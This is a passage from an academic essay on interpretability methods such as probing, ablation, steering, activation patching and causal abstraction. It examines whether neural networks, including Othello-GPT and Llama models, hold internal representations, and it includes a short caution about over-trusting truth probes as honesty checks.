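D(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log₂(p / q) over the labels. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the condition requires the proxies for other properties to give nearly the same probabilities as before. This corresponds to Woodward's requirement that an intervention change one cause and leave the others unchanged.

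For Harding, a system uses the information about Z on an input if and only if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the output worse "in an expected way". Suppose a language model has to continue "The man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" a probability of 1%. Its uncertainty about the verb's number is

−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

| | is | are | was | were | Uncertainty about number |
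|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.08 bits |
| Number removed | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Something else disturbed | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.08 bits |

If the model used information about number and the intervention removed all of it, "is" and "are" should each end up with a probability of about 50%. A shift from "is" to "was" would also make the answer worse if the task calls for the present tense. But the model would still give singular verbs as much probability as before, so the intervention must have disturbed something else, such as tense.

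Even a shift to 50% each can mislead. Harding describes an intervention on number that also scrambles the information about which words depend on which. The model might then give the verbs equal probability because it no longer connects the verb with "man". To rule this out, researchers can run a probe for sentence structure before and after the intervention. They can also test the model on sentences with verbs like "sang", which have the same form in the singular and the plural. If the model gets worse at these too, the intervention has failed the control condition.

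No experiment can check every proxy or every other property, so Harding treats the conditions as ideals that experiments approximate. Researchers can train several probes and treat them as a sample. They can also control for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and compare an intervention's side effects with those of random changes of the same size. If two properties always occur together and no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

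An intervention in an early layer can be hard to assess from the output alone, because backup mechanisms in later layers may hide its effect, or a small disturbance may grow into strange behaviour. Harding suggests also checking how the intervention changes the prediction one could read off each later layer.

### Correcting a misread sentence

To test for misrepresentation, researchers need to change what a vector presents as the case. Let q be a set of probabilities over the labels. The *modify* condition is

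D(q, g_Z(a(h))) < D(q, g_Z(h)) for every g_Z

In words, the intervention must move every proxy's answer closer to q. The *correct* condition is the special case where q is the truth, p:

D(p, g_Z(a(h))) < D(p, g_Z(h)) for every g_Z

Both kinds of intervention must also meet the control condition. A vector misrepresents Z if and only if correcting it improves the output in an expected way.

BERT wrongly rejected "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The correct label, "noun", has a true probability of 1. If the proxies give it a probability of 0.1, the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.1), or about 3.3 bits. An intervention that raises the proxies' probability for "noun" to 0.8 reduces the divergence to about 0.3 bits. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, this supports the claim that the vector misrepresented "waltzes". If its output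 doesn't change, the error is probably elsewhere, perhaps in another layer.

An intervention that made BERT accept everything would also produce the improvement. One could check for this by applying the same change to "John danced waltzes across room the", which BERT should still reject.

### Removing or adding a direction

*Iterative nullspace projection* approximates the ablate condition. Researchers train a linear probe to predict a property, then remove the part of each activation vector that the probe uses. They repeat this with a new probe on what remains until no linear probe can predict the property.

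Harding identifies two weaknesses in this method. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property, so later layers might too. The method also removes information about any other property whose direction overlaps with the removed one. For example, in the network with two neurons and directions for fur, wheels and writing, removing the fur direction sets the first neuron to zero. The result for wheels then falls from 1 to 0.75 for a picture with only wheels, and rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for a picture with both fur and wheels. An experimenter who removed "fur" and saw the network make different judgements about cars could wrongly conclude that the network uses fur to recognise them.

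Steering adds a direction instead of removing one, and the overlap causes trouble here too. Suppose someone adds twice the fur direction to the vector for a picture with only wheels:

(−0.5, 0.87) + 2 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0.87)

The result for fur is now 1.5, but no picture can produce more than 1, so the change has put the activations outside their normal range. The result for wheels has fallen to zero, so the change has also erased a property it was supposed to leave alone.

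Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such departures from the normal range are common. They examined three kinds of intervention in language models, including one that moves activations along the average difference between two groups of inputs. All three produced activations that differed from those the model produces without intervention, even when the model's behaviour changed as intended. They also note that some experiments have multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15.

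A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it sends activity through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether a departure matters depends partly on the claim being tested. One that never affects the output leaves claims about the output intact, but may undermine a claim about the steps in between. Grant and colleagues also reduced the departures in a language model with 7 billion parameters by penalising them during the search for an intervention, with no loss of accuracy. They regard this as a first step, since the penalty also discourages harmless departures.

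### Swapping activations between inputs

*Activation patching* copies activations from one input to another, so researchers don't have to invent values. They might run a model on "The man next to the counter" and replace its activation vector at some layer with the one from "The men next to the counter". If the model then writes "are", something in the vector carried the noun's number to the output.

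Swapping in a vector from a second input that differs in only one property seems to meet the modify condition without probes. But such inputs are hard to find outside simple grammatical tests. Harding also points out that the method assumes the vector from the second input represents that input correctly, which makes it a poor test for misrepresentation. To explain the error about "waltzes", we want to know what BERT would have done if it had represented that sentence correctly, but swapping shows only what BERT does with a vector from another sentence.

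Copying a whole vector also moves everything else that the vector carries. *Distributed alignment search* therefore learns which part to copy, by training one direction or a small set of them so that swapping the activations along them produces the desired output. Copying only part of a vector can again create activations that no input would produce. Suppose that a layer's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

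### Effects through unused pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network in which a swap succeeds for the wrong reason. For an input x, the network's three units have activations (x, 0, x), and we can suppose the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries information from input to output.

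Now take a run with input 0, and swap in the activations from a run with input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units. This adds half of the difference in the first unit to each of them:

(0, 0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1

The output is exactly what input 1 would have produced, even though the swap did not change the unit that normally determines the output. The paper suggests repeating the swap along only the part of the direction that affects later steps. In this example, that part is the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the repeated swap has no effect.

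Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute this conclusion. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Parasite Features* that Wu's group replied that using directions that don't affect later layers isn't a problem in itself. This seems right if the claim is only that the swap controls the output, but it doesn't support the claim that the swapped part is what normally carries the information.

Sutter and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which a swap appears to show that a model chooses between "is" and "are" by gender. Take a model that handles number correctly, and add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but connects to nothing downstream, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose the new neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a separate number direction is −1 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are then (−2, −1) and (2, −1).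 Swapping the component of "woman" along the direction halfway between these two axes into "man" gives (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The two nouns differ only in gender, but a swap along this direction also changes the number value, which determines the verb.

They call such a combination a *parasite feature*. Testing the model without an intervention would expose this one, because the model still continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". But trained alignment searches also found parasite features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. These searches used only linear maps, so restricting the search to directions doesn't prevent the problem.

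Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often learned swaps exploit unused pathways by planting such pathways in language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal behaviour. On a task about gender, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search came mainly through planted pathways that were visible in individual units. The search still succeeded when it had no access to the directions the model really used. These figures show how readily the search exploits an existing pathway, but not how common such pathways are in ordinary models. When the pathway produced unusual activity in individual units, a test for such activity could detect the false successes, with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00.

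In ordinary models, one warning sign is that changing part of a vector has more effect than changing all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared interventions on learned directions with copying the entire vector, which involves no training and so can only pass on what the network itself computed. The comparison covered 18,221 places in six small language models, where a place is one region of a sentence at one layer. At 16,489 of these, or about 90%, intervening on the learned direction changed the output significantly more than copying the entire vector did.

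This can happen with a vector of just two numbers. Suppose that switching inputs changes the vector by (1, 0) and that the output is the sum of the two numbers. Copying the whole vector raises the output by 1. A swap along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis changes the vector by about (0.85, 0.35), which raises the output by about 1.2. The extra effect comes from the second number, which switching inputs never changes.

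Tanyel and Ayvaz also used sentence pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. At the last step before the output, the learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the entire input in all 84 combinations of model and task. The models' median effects ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 times the effect of replacing the input. Most of the excess came from the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input instead, the median difference from that effect was 3% across all their tasks.

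Swapping a learned direction can have an effect even where the network doesn't seem to pass anything on. At about 4,300 places, swapping the learned direction had a significant positive effect but copying the whole vector did not, even when the researchers copied another region of the same layer along with the vector. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of the new input. A map of every place where a learned swap works would include places that the network doesn't normally use for the task.

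### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often want to test a whole explanation rather than whether a network uses a single property. *Causal abstraction* compares a network with a simpler causal model, such as an algorithm, under many interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with the *hierarchical equality task*. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether the two values are equal.

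Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

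The most informative interventions give answers that neither input would produce on its own. Suppose the first input is circle, circle and star, moon. Only its first pair matches, so the answer is "no". A second input, circle, star and moon, moon, also gives "no", because only its second pair matches. If we replace B₁ in the first run with its value from the second, neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm answers "yes". If the network works the same way, copying the part that corresponds to B₁ from the second run into the first should make it answer "yes" too. Researchers measure the match by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

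Agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents B₁, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes. *Constructive* abstraction specifies the location by assigning a separate group of the network's variables to each variable in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network in which this assignment is easy. One unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are numbers for the first two objects, and both units replace negative results with zero. The two units have the same value only when the objects match, so together they are the vehicle for B₁.

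Researchers found no such grouping of neurons in a network trained on the task. But when they rotated the axes of a layer's activation space, they found directions that behaved like the algorithm's variables. So the vehicles are more abstract than neurons. Geiger and colleagues compare them to sets of points in activation space, as Shea proposed, and here a flat boundary can separate the sets.

They also discuss a circuit where the vehicle is even more abstract. One part, D₁, registers whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses D₁. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. We can still calculate B₂ from D₁ and D₂, so the circuit's states translate perfectly into the algorithm's. But changing D₁ alone doesn't affect the answer. To change B₁, we have to make D₂ compute a different function, so Geiger and colleagues suggest that the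 vehicle here is best understood through operations on the circuit rather than as a set of states.

On the mechanistic approach, this use of "vehicle" is too broad. A vehicle is a state that other parts use, and no part of the circuit uses a state that indicates whether the first pair matches. Making D₂ compute a different function replaces part of the mechanism, so it doesn't show what the original part did.

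Abstraction also has a version of the disjunction problem. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents this pair, but another algorithm, with this exception built in, matches the network perfectly and leaves no error to explain. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer the less accurate algorithm because it is simpler, or because the larger system tends to correct the exceptional answer.

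### Whether any network matches any algorithm

The choice of τ can make causal abstraction trivial. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if τ can be as complicated as we like, every network matches every algorithm, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
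3. At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a vector identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough map can therefore work like a lookup table. For each swap, it identifies the inputs involved, retrieves the algorithm's answer, and selects activations that make the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network's output then matches the algorithm's because of the table rather than because of how the network works.

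Sutter and colleagues also found such matches in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. On hierarchical equality, a non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained network. Their next task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Non-linear maps matched untrained language models to an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy. Such maps also matched two small trained models that had never learned the task to the algorithm, though less accurately.

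Linear maps produced a near-perfect match for the sentences only after the model had been trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. But requiring linear maps means assuming that networks store the relevant properties linearly, which is partly what researchers want to find out. It would also exclude any non-linear vehicle. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. The later work on parasite features makes the dilemma worse by showing that linear maps can also produce false matches.

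### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm it matches in this way, but only in a minimal sense, and they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should let us predict what a system will do in cases not yet studied. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by using the general algorithm, we can expect the child to solve it with arrows too, as long as the child can tell "up" from "down". A lookup table for shapes and faces would give us no basis for that prediction.

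Some evidence supports this reply. Sutter and colleagues' map had low accuracy on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from examples or that a learned one will work on new inputs. According to Geiger and colleagues, other researchers used linear maps to find causal variables in language models, and these helped predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar variants of a task. One such task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

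However, generalisation does not rule out every misleading intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested learned directions on new sentence pairs, and the excess effect often remained. A direction that exploits the same unused pathway for every name will also work for new names. The three-unit network is the clearest example, since the misleading swap works for any pair of inputs.

Predicting whether a swap will work on new inputs is therefore a weaker test than predicting what the network will do by itself. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly distinguishes explanations that match only a model's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. To show that the steps match, researchers need evidence that the part they changed normally affects what the network does. They could, for example, compare the swap with copying the whole vector.

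### Which conditions an intervention tests

Interventions test action guidance more directly than they test Gładziejewski's other three conditions for a representation. When researchers change a vector but not the text, the input still contains "man". If the verb nevertheless matches the changed vector, later steps must be using that vector. A successful correction also shows that the state can be wrong in a way that affects performance, but not that the network can detect the error.

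Interventions on a single property don't test whether the vehicle works because its structure resembles the target's. Testing that would take something like the imaginary experiment on the rat's map. Such interventions also don't show that the vehicle can work without contact with its target. For example, a vector that registers the grammatical number of "man" may depend on that word throughout the computation.

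A relay such as Ramsey's firing pin can pass both of Harding's tests. Blocking the pin stops the gun from firing, and if the pin is stuck, moving it as the trigger requires makes the gun work again. Harding can accept this result because she doesn't offer her criteria as a definition. But passing her tests isn't enough to show that a state is a stand-in.

The tests also don't determine what the state is about, because researchers choose the task and the labels. A swap from "man" to "men" changes both the noun's grammatical number and how many people the sentence describes. Swapping in the vector for "scissors", which is grammatically plural even when there is one pair, would help separate these two properties.

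## Game boards, maps and beliefs: cases from trained networks

A record of the moves in a board game doesn't include the position on the board, so a network that receives only the moves could use something that stands in for the position. By contrast, the word "man" is in the text whenever a language model has to use its grammatical number.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose White starts with discs on D5 and E4, and Black with discs on D4 and E5. Black plays C5, which turns D5 black, and White replies with C4, which turns D4 white. The record of this game is just "C5, C4". It doesn't include the changes to D4 and D5, so a reader has to work them out to find the next legal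 moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue such records. Its 60 tokens each stood for a square where a player can place a disc, and it received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games between people. The first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. They then trained a new copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%, so it hadn't simply memorised sequences.

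### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network, and the researchers concluded that the trained network represented the board non-linearly.

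Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the problem lay in the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe then got 99.6% of squares right at the best layer, compared with at most 37% on an untrained network. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. A linear probe can't work out the colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, just as it couldn't tell whether a picture had exactly one of fur and wheels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for the board succeeded even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

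### Editing the board

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that the probe might have learned the rules of Othello itself and worked out the board from a list of moves in the activations. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activations that supposedly represent the board and see which moves the network then predicts.

After Black opens with C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose an experimenter edits the activations so that the probe decodes a white disc on D5 instead of a black one. On that board, White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5. If later layers use the edited state, B5, D3 and F5 should replace C6 among the network's top moves. No legal game leads to the edited position, because Black's disc on C5 would have trapped nothing.

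Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits that produced reachable positions and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones, changing the activations over five successive layers. They counted as errors any illegal moves among the network's top choices and any legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a probe's direction to the activations at every layer, averaging 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

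This is strong evidence that later layers use the state, because the network's moves fitted boards that no record of moves could have produced. The probes were also trained only to read the board, so their training didn't favour directions with an exaggerated effect on the output, as training a swap can. But the edits were forceful, and Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), who repeated them at all eight layers in *MetaOthello*, caution that this may intervene more than necessary. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only when they edited later layers too. Later layers can apparently still draw on the record of moves.

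### How much of the play depends on the board

Nanda and colleagues also compared the layer at which the probes first decoded the whole board correctly with the layer at which the network first had the right moves. From about move 30, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so the network may not need the whole board to find legal moves. Yet edits still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without edits. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, at least one of which uses the board state.

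Some candidates for the consumer are known. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short rules about the board accurately predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in one of the later layers. Such a rule might require three squares in a row along a diagonal to be empty, "yours" and "mine", in that order, which makes a move to the empty square legal. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the cases where that pattern made it legal, but in only 0.76% of the cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the rules describe. Other mechanisms must also contribute, because the move usually kept much of its probability.

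A large collection of local rules is less impressive than a general grasp of Othello, but it isn't evidence against the claim that the network represents the board state. The consumer of a representation can be a collection of rules, as long as those rules use the represented board state.

Further support comes from Chawla and colleagues, who trained single networks on records from two versions of the game. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour, so the same moves can lead to different positions. Editing the network's board state for one version worked nearly as well with directions learned from the other version as with its own. A separate signal, which builds up in the fourth and fifth layers, selects the rules. When a record fitted both games, ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability the network gave to moves that were legal in only one of them. Steering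 this signal raised that share to 68% or cut it to 1%. The network thus uses largely the same board state for both games, and a different part determines how to apply the rules to it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the models' final activations matched closely after a linear transformation. This shows that the models share a structure, but not that any of them uses it. After training on all the synthetic games, the models made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time when producing one move, but had error rates of 2.8–6.2% when producing two in a row. This is puzzling because a legal first move gives the model another ordinary game record to continue, so if it updated its board reliably, the second move should be about as easy as the first. At the least, we can't infer from a decodable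 board that a model can plan ahead.

### Yetman's case for representation

Yetman argues that Othello-GPT's board states are representations in the sense that matters for explaining cognition. He offers four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature:

- **Information.** The state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability.** The system is able to use this information.
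- **Behaviour.** Using it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature, so that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
- **Role.** The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman considers the rival explanation that the network works like a look-up table, which retrieves a stored answer for each input. But the network could handle games that open with C5 even when Li and colleagues had removed all such games from its training data, and a look-up table would have had no entries for them. Yetman doesn't think good behaviour alone can establish representation, since a driver might reach an unfamiliar school by using a map or by always turning right. He therefore relies on the probes for the first two conditions and on the edits for the other two.

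The argument rules out a look-up table but not a relay, because relays also generalise. A firing pin works however the shooter pulls the trigger, and it arguably meets all four conditions. The board state differs from a firing pin because no single square triggers a fixed response. In the example, changing D5 alone removed one legal move and added three, and the moves it affects depend on the surrounding discs. A later part of the network has to combine the states of several squares to find a move, much as the monkey had to compare a remembered location with a new one.

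Yetman doesn't require that a representation be able to misrepresent, because an accurate map can lead to failure if the traveller uses it badly. The edits show that the board state can misrepresent anyway. An edited vector represents D5 as white when it is black, and the network then favours moves that are illegal in the actual game. It is less clear whether the network's natural mistakes also come from a wrong board state. To find out, researchers would have to correct the board state and see whether the network then chose a legal move.

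The board state also seems to be weakly decouplable in Gładziejewski's sense. The moves determine both the position and the vector, but the position never acts on the vector. Strong decouplability would require something more, such as trying out moves internally before choosing one. None of these experiments shows that, or that the network detects its errors. When a layer restores an edited disc, it may just be adding what it would have computed from the moves without the edit.

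### A model of the world or a record of the input

A network could keep a perfect record of its input without modelling anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make the difference precise. Let w be a state of the world and α(w) the data that the network receives about it. The network's early layers, f, turn these data into activations. The activations contain a *world model* if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, and a simple description φ of the world such that

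g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

In practice the two sides need only be approximately equal. For Othello-GPT, w is a game, α writes down its moves, φ gives the position on the board, and g is the probe. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers φ(w) directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* only if no simple function recovers it from the output. A network trained to report the sentiment of a text, for example, would unsurprisingly have a state that registers sentiment.
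- It is *causal* only if it determines some aspect of the output.

By this standard, Othello-GPT has a record of which squares are occupied and a model of the discs' colours. A square is occupied if its token appears in the list of moves (or if it is one of the four in the centre), so a linear function of the input can identify the empty squares. Nanda and colleagues found that the network does little more than this. The first layer's attention step copies forward which squares players have used, and after that step a probe could already distinguish empty squares from full ones 98.9% of the time. The colours, however, depend on which discs each move trapped. They also count as emergent, since a list of legal moves doesn't determine the colour of every disc. The claim that Othello-GPT has a learned model of the world therefore rests on the colours alone.

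Chess networks also appear to have such states. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes work in which linear probes recovered which piece was on each square, and edits changed the predicted moves in the expected way. For general-purpose systems, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect at most *local* world models, which work only for some inputs.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't require finding the state. Researchers repeatedly adapt a network to small artificial datasets that fit a proposed world model, then examine how it extrapolates. If the network has learned that model, it should tend to extrapolate in ways that respect the model's states. For instance, a network trained on planetary orbits should favour functions that obey Newton's mechanics. Passing the test would help to establish robust behaviour, one of Yetman's conditions, but it wouldn't locate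 a vehicle.

### Places and dates

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, looked for a model of the world in networks trained on ordinary text. They gave the names of places and other items to Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name. Linear probes trained on the vectors for some names could predict latitude and longitude, or a date, for others. A prompt can name Paris without including its location, so the model must have acquired this information in training.

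The claim that the layers compute a map is harder to support, because the starting vectors, and even counts of which words occur together, already contain some of the geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore say more work is needed before anyone can call the decoded geography and chronology a *learned* world model.

Gurnee and Tegmark note that decoding information from a model doesn't imply that the model uses it. *More than Correlation* (2023) takes up whether it does, a causal question that interventions on the activations could answer. Such interventions could show that later layers rely on a place's coordinates, but they wouldn't alone show that those layers rely on the geometry. A model might use a state near Paris's coordinates just to retrieve the word "France", as a driver might use a postcode without knowing how far away anything is.

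A better test would be to change the model's coordinates for a city and then put several kinds of question to it. If the model uses a map, its answers about distances, compass directions and neighbouring towns should all change to fit the new location, just as changing one link in the rat's map changed three routes. If only one kind of answer changed, the coordinates would look more like a label.

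### Structure that a computation uses

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to an unseen listener who calls out legal moves in your game and turns out to have laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that shows the exact position. The comparison is helpful, but the seeds are arranged spatially, and the experiments haven't shown that the network's internal state has this structure, because the probes read each square separately. Li and colleagues did find that the directions for neighbouring squares formed a rough grid when plotted, but a more jumbled grid also appeared for an untrained network.

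A neuron that checks three squares in a row needs a connection to the direction that represents each square, but it would work just as well if those directions were scattered around activation space. The board state might therefore be a list of 64 entries, each matching a square, and the network might not use any relations among the entries.

Chawla and colleagues found a more striking geometric match in a network trained on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had an average similarity of only 0.03, about chance level. After the rotation that best aligned them, it was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Applying a single rotation to the activations for an ordinary game, at any layer but the last, also made the network predict nearly perfect moves for the scrambled version. So the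 relations among states don't depend on what the squares are called. But the rotated vector may work only because it is close to the one that the same game with scrambled names would have produced, without any later step comparing states with each other.

Gurnee and colleagues' 2026 study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better case. The model's attention steps compare the vector for the character count with the vector for the line width. If the width is 80 and the count is 72, the relation between the vectors corresponds to the eight characters left, too few for a nine-letter word. One step receives both vectors and computes with their relation, as Mallory's test requires.

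If someone shuffled the points on one of the two curves, each count would still have its own vector, and a look-up table could still use it. But the comparison in the attention step would fail, because it depends on nearby counts having nearby vectors. The imaginary thermostat, by contrast, keeps working when its shapes are scrambled. The study's main intervention replaced one count with another and didn't shuffle the curve, so the dependence on structure is an inference from how the attention step works. The inference is a good one because that step multiplies the two vectors directly.

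An older behavioural experiment did vary the structure. As Yetman describes it, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model sixty examples of colours and their numerical codes, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they reassigned all the codes but kept the relations among colours, and 13% when they assigned codes at random. So success depended on whether the relations matched, roughly as in the imaginary experiment on the rat's map. But the experiment changed the examples and not the model's activations, so it doesn't identify a vehicle.

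### Truth and belief

Some researchers look for a state that registers whether a statement is true. To count as a belief, such a state has to do more than carry information. Yetman reports four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025. The state should be *accurate* on matters we would expect the model to have information about. It should be *coherent*, so that it doesn't register both a statement and its negation as true. It should be *uniform*, working the same way across subjects. The model should also *use* it "in a role appropriate for belief" when it produces text.

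Levinstein and Herrmann had already found in 2024 that accurate probes could fail on negated statements. They trained probes on an early Llama model with six sets of true and false statements, and the probes' accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 97.3%. Accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. A probe that classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true has evidently learned to detect something other than truth.

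Yetman replies that such a probe still reveals some information about truth, even if the activations correlate more directly with another property. He compares this with cells in the visual cortex, which respond to patterns on the retina but help the brain to identify objects. The comparison supports the claim that the activations carry information about truth, but it doesn't show that the model has beliefs. The brain processes the visual signals as information about objects, whereas the probes don't show that the model processes these activations as information about truth.

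The tests by von Klinski and colleagues are relevant to uniformity. Most earlier probes failed when truth conflicted with obedience to instructions. A new probe trained on data that separated the two did well, but the researchers expect that other confounders remain.

None of these results bears on how a model uses its internal states. Researchers have steered models by adding "truthful" vectors to their activations, and this might well make a model write more true sentences. But a vector that makes a model write in the style of an encyclopedia would do that too. To show that a state plays the role of a belief, researchers would have to change what it registers about one fact and find suitable changes in all the behavior that depends on that fact. For example, a model that came to "believe" a shop had closed should stop recommending it, suggest another one and leave the closed shop out of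 a planned route.

A weaker standard can be dangerous in practice. A company that finds a direction separating true answers from false ones in its tests might announce that it can read its model's beliefs, then assume the model is being honest whenever the probe scores an answer as true, and stop checking. But one of the earlier probes had an AUROC of 0.03 when truth and obedience conflicted, which means it would rank a false answer that obeyed the instructions above a true answer that broke them about 97% of the time. The probe could still help flag false answers to the kinds of question on which it had been reliable. That use doesn't require the model to have beliefs, and its success doesn't show that the model has them.

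In the table below, "tested" means that an experiment directly tested the condition, "inferred" means that the conclusion is based on how the system works, and "untested" means that none of the studies above tested the condition.

| Case | Information | Use by later parts | Exploited structure | Decouplability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board in Othello-GPT | Tested: 1.7% probe error, 25.4% untrained | Tested: moves fit edited boards | Untested: may be an inventory of squares | Weak grade inferred; planning ahead untested | Tested with edited boards; natural errors and error detection untested |
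| Places and dates in Llama-2 | Tested: linear probes predict coordinates and dates | Open: decoding can't settle it | Untested | Inferred only if the model uses the state, since the places are absent | Untested |
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tested: linear formula explains 98.5% of variation | Tested: replacing the count moves the line break | Inferred from the attention step | Untested | Tested with replaced counts; error detection untested |
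| Truth in language models | Tested: often reflects obedience or another property | Steering tried; role of belief untested | Untested; coherence under negation tested and failed in an early Llama model | Untested | Untested: a probe's mistake needn't be the model's |

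## Whether a language model's states are about the world or about text

When a language model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it may use an internal state that represents the city. But the state could instead represent a pattern of words, since "Paris" usually follows that phrase. The two are hard to tell apart because most of what people write about France is true. Williams and colleagues leave open whether language models have states about things in the world or only about grammar and which words occur together.

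### The vector grounding problem

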